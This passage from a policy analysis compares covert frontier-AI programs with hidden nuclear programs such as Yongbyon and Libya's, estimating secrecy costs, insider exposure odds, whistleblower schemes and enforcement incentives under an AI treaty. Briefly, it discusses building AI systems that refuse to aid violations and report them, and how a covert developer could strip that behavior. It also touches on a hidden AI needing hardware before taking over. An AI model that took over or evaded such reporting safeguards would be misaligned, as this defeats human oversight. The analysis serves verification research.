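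The covert program also has to compete with open programs, whose computing power is growing rapidly. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so 500,000 hidden ones would be less than 0.001% of the total. A program that small could break the rules for years without gaining much power over its rivals.

The same program would matter more if everyone else had stopped. The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI that is closer to what Scher and colleagues propose. Some readers wanted governments to go further and dismantle the factories that make AI chips. One of the scenario's authors replied that a covert program with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage in that case. By 2040 it might have improved its methods by a factor of 10 to 100, or 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, and be a few years from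 automating AI research. The reader who had proposed dismantling the factories was less worried, because a hidden AI without a large stock of computers and robots to take over would first have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

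## People, suppliers and the cost of being caught

To stay hidden for years, a program needs its scientists, builders and suppliers to keep quiet. This part of the penalty should carry over from nuclear programs to AI better than the other parts, because it comes from how organizations work rather than from physics. But the two kinds of program differ in how many people they involve and in what the owner loses if someone talks.

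### How secrecy slows an organization

A secret project has to approach candidates quietly and vet them first, whereas an open one can advertise for staff. Tschirhart and Stockton write that a standard government background check can take months or even years. They expect a secret national AI project to need stricter screening than the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak.

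Managers of a secret project have to limit what each person knows. Restricting an engineer's knowledge to one component prevents her from betraying the whole project, but also from spotting a mistake in another team's work or learning that someone has already solved her problem. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail for investigators. A project that kept fewer records would leave less evidence but would probably repeat more failed experiments.

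Secrecy slows purchasing too. A covert program cannot invite open bids, so it has fewer suppliers to choose from and little recourse if the goods are faulty. Front companies add middlemen and still leave traces. *Signals in the Noise*, from the nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI, describes a two-year pilot project that looked for signs of proliferation in publicly available data. Smugglers who forge documents and launder money still rely on ordinary banks, shippers and company registries, which keep records.

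Nobody has measured how much time this adds, but a delay of the same length costs an AI developer more than it costs a nuclear program. If 29,000 H100s stood idle for six months while the developer vetted its staff, the lost rent at $2 per chip per hour would be about $250 million. That is more than ten times Kemp's lowest estimate for a small centrifuge plant. A developer that owns its chips openly could rent them out while it waits.

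AI projects that aren't secret can also move very fast, so any delay is larger by comparison. Epoch AI cites reports that the first Colossus data center took 122 days to build, although its owner had heard it would take two years. Six months of vetting would take longer than building it did.

### What outsiders knew about Yongbyon

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a hall full of centrifuges at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In *What I Found in North Korea*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected a few dozen first-generation machines. His hosts told him there were 2,000, with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. If North Korea reconfigured the plant to make highly enriched uranium, it could produce about 1.6 significant quantities a year.

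Outsiders already knew a good deal about the program. According to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*, American intelligence had suspected it since the late 1990s. A. Q. Khan had supplied about two dozen centrifuges, and North Korean engineers had visited his laboratory in Pakistan. North Korea had also tried to buy electrical equipment and large quantities of high-strength aluminum tubes, both suited to centrifuges. Hecker considers the purchases and the cooperation with Pakistan the best indicators of the program's progress. This evidence led the CIA to conclude in 2002 that North Korea could be making enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs a year by the middle of the decade.

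In 2008 North Korea let Americans inspect some of the aluminum tubes it had bought, to prove that they were not for enrichment, but scientists found traces of enriched uranium on them.

But the purchases did not show where the centrifuges were. A month before Hecker's visit, two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that North Korea had probably progressed to at least a pilot plant. UPI (2010) reported that they thought the plant would be hard to find. One of them quoted a Western intelligence official who said it could have been at any of thousands of sites.

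The plant was in fact at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, in a former fuel factory that Hecker had visited in February 2008. Crail notes in *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* that American officials were at the site until April 2009 to confirm that the factory remained disabled. North Korea said it began building the centrifuge hall that same month. Satellite images showed the building's new blue roof, about 120 meters long, but not what was under it.

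Hecker did not believe North Korea had built the whole plant in 19 months. He thought it had probably run the machines elsewhere for years and then moved them. A decade later, Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, still described the location of the earlier research as unknown (*North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, 2020).

The purchases were therefore the decisive evidence that a program existed, but the outside world learned of the plant only because North Korea chose to show it. Satellites became more useful once analysts knew which site to watch. In early 2015, melted snow around a second hall at Yongbyon suggested that equipment inside was giving off heat.

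### Programs exposed by suppliers and insiders

Libya's suppliers exposed its nuclear program. In October 2003, American and European officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had already begun talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons, but the cargo was hard to explain away, and the government gave up the program that December.

Libya's exposure then produced evidence against North Korea. Inspectors in Libya found uranium hexafluoride gas, and the United States believed it came from North Korea. Crail writes that this added to suspicions about North Korea, which denied having a plant to make the gas. When programs share a supplier, one program's mistakes can expose the others. A covert AI developer that bought from a chip smuggler would take the same risk, because the smuggler would probably have other customers.

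The Manhattan Project's vetting did not keep out Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who spied for the Soviet Union. The American government then revealed more by publishing the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, soon after the bombing of Japan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who found that Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide to separating isotopes and a checklist of problems to solve. Fuchs's information was more decisive for the bomb's design, while the report showed how large an effort the whole program required.

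### How many people a hidden AI project needs

Large data centers need large construction crews, and Epoch AI notes that vetting thousands of people from several organizations is hard. Abilene had about 3,000 workers, but its developer planned to expand the site to 1.2 GW. If crew size scaled with power, the 40 MW site in the earlier example would need only about 100 workers. This estimate is crude because some jobs need a similar crew at any size. The workers would know they were building a data center but might not know that anyone planned to use it to break a treaty.

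It would be harder to keep the truth from the researchers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the people whom developers have publicly credited with work on three leading models or model families.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as data center staff. GPT-4's figures also exclude Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

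These researchers come from a small pool. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people are relevant to frontier AI development, although different definitions give anything from thousands to tens of millions. A small pool makes secret recruitment difficult, because intelligence agencies can watch the best-known researchers and notice who hires them. Police could also pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join one.

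Specialized suppliers add further risk. A developer that put its data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's staff could report it. Any secret site also involves chip and power suppliers, maintenance and security staff, and people who handle contracts and payments. A hidden training run inside a declared data center avoids most of these extra people, but it still needs researchers, managers and officials who know about it.

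A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of insiders. If each of n people has an independent chance q of exposing the project in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so within T years is

1 − (1 − q)^(nT)

The table uses an invented value of 0.1% for q. The earlier estimate for a complete AI project on 29,000 H100s was 1.2 to 2.8 years, so the table uses three years for most of the AI cases.

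| Project | People who know | Years | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small centrifuge plant | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| Final training run only, GPT-4's core contributors | 85 | 0.27 | 2% |
| Highly automated AI project | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| AI project with all of GPT-4's contributors | 287 | 3 | 58% |
| AI project with all of Gemini's contributors | 1,254 | 3 | 98% |

The figure of 40 people for the centrifuge plant is roughly Kemp's estimate of the staff needed to build one. An AI project on the scale of GPT-4 would be riskier than the plant, even though it would finish sooner. But people do not decide whether to inform independently of each other. A loyal, closely watched team might have a much lower q, while one unhappy group could produce several informants at once.

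### Whether AI could replace the insiders

Small teams can do early AI research. Scher cites a study which found that developers created about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to surpass the leading models would eventually need more chips and probably more people to run them.

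Automation could further reduce the number of researchers needed. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, although people remained important. He expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. By the time an agreement took effect, AI systems might be doing much or all of the research.

That would weaken the evidence that insiders can provide. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people, because doing so raises fewer legal and moral objections.

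Some people would still have to know about a covert project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that leaders, builders and maintenance staff could remain involved even if AI systems did all the engineering. It also suggests requiring these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert developer could remove that behavior, but whoever removed it would be another potential informant.

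Replacing researchers with AI also takes chips. A covert project would probably have far fewer chips than OpenAI planned to use for its automated research "intern", so it could not automate on that scale. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, the AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow rapid AI progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Automation therefore lowers the penalty for people but raises the penalties for chips and power.

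### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Human sources are among the few methods governments could soon use to find secret AI projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible and ready within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs to complement technical searches, which cannot completely rule out hidden facilities, even ones as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

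*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people. It finds all three relatively well established but unproven against a determined state.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well people can lie |
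| National intelligence | May work without the other side's consent | Hard for other countries to check |

The proposed whistleblower program is designed for employees whose government may be monitoring their phones and computers. A treaty could require relevant staff to make regular visits of equal length to a building that inspectors control, so that observers outside couldn't tell who had reported a violation. Inspectors could also ask employees to check their employer's declarations against what they know. An employee could then notice a false statement without knowing about the whole violation.

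Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards might attract false accusations, so a reward program could pay only when it had independent confirmation.

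Interviews would be more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. The AI Futures Project favors developing lie detectors faster if the work is done openly, so that no single company or government controls them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

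Intelligence agencies have the best record of the three at detecting hidden nuclear programs. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human spies will become more important as AI floods the world with disinformation and makes electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate, which could make human sources harder to run.

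None of these methods has had a real test on AI. The nuclear cases suggest that people and purchases can reveal a program, but they also show that a government can know about one for years without finding its main plant.

### What a developer loses when caught

The risk of discovery is part of the penalty even for a program that nobody finds. Its simplest measure is

Expected loss = probability of detection × value of what is lost

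When a nuclear program is caught, the equipment is a small part of what the state stands to lose. The centrifuges have little resale value, but a small plant may have cost only $20 million. Sanctions and military attacks, such as Israel's strike on Syria's reactor, can cost far more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran as a sign that detecting covert programs early is urgent.

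Exposure does not always lead to such losses. After his visit to Yongbyon, Hecker wrote that a military attack was out of the question and that tighter sanctions were a dead end. North Korea already had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs, so its enemies had to be more careful than Syria's.

AI chips keep much more of their value. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier, although Nvidia launched the chip in 2023. Rents for older chips normally fall as better ones appear, but demand has grown faster than supply. If inspectors stopped a forbidden run but let the owner keep the chips, the owner could sell them or rent them out.

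That protection may not last. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, and rents could then start falling again. A treaty could also ban the sale of unregistered chips, so their owner could sell them only on the black market.

The table shows how much the punishment matters if the chips cost $1 billion, the chance of detection is 30%, and success would be worth $5 billion to the developer. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from being caught.

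| What happens after detection | Loss | Expected loss at 30% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer resells its chips at 80% of the price | $200 million | $60 million | 96% |
| Inspectors confiscate the chips | $1 billion | $300 million | 83% |
| Inspectors confiscate the chips, and sanctions cost $10 billion | $11 billion | $3.3 billion | 31% |

These figures are invented, and a government that wants a decisive military advantage might value success at far more than $5 billion. The calculation also assumes that detection stops the project, but it might not if training has already finished.

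The high resale value of chips makes cheating less costly to attempt, but it also helps inspectors by making it less costly to stop. A developer that receives a warning can return its chips to ordinary work and recover most of its money, while a state that abandons a secret centrifuge plant has to write it off.

A treaty could increase the penalties for violations by confiscating chips, cutting violators off from new ones and punishing the people involved. Losing access to new chips would hurt most during a shortage. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 leaves criminal penalties to each country, but Scher thinks they could include prison. He informally estimates that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban.

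A government running its own covert project would not imprison its staff for obeying orders. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare it a serious offense to take part, even under orders. This might make some officials more willing to report a project, but harsh penalties could also silence people who have already taken part, unless the treaty offered them amnesty.

### When suspicion leads to action

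A penalty deters only if someone is willing to impose it. The expected loss therefore also depends on the chance that detection leads to action:

Expected loss = probability of detection × probability of action × value of what is lost

If the chance of detection is 30% but governments act on only one in five detections, a developer's expected loss from having $1 billion of chips confiscated falls from $300 million to $60 million. The expected loss is also $60 million if governments always act but the developer can resell its chips.

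North Korea's neighbors and the United States had reasons to hesitate. The American government confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002 and then ended a 1994 agreement that had frozen its plutonium program. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted plutonium from its stored fuel and built its first bomb. Hecker blames this on the decision to end the agreement without preparing for what would follow, not on faulty intelligence.

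In 2007 and 2008, negotiators instead concentrated on plutonium, and North Korea disabled its reactor and plutonium separation plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program* argues that this would probably not have happened if the negotiators had also raised their suspicions about enrichment. Governments may ignore good evidence when acting on it would endanger something else they want.

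A plausible civilian explanation makes action even harder. North Korea said the Yongbyon plant would make fuel for a small power reactor that it was already building. Hecker thought that shutting down the plutonium program had been achievable, but that the uranium program would be much harder to stop because its peaceful justification was more credible.

AI developers have an even better excuse, since ordinary companies own most of the world's chips and use them for ordinary work. An intelligence agency that found an unknown data center would still have to show that someone was using it for forbidden training. A treaty could remove much of that difficulty by banning large undeclared data centers, whatever their use.

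For less clear cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors first ask for clarification and then investigate the suspicious site or organization. A treaty could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. But these powers work only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever done so.
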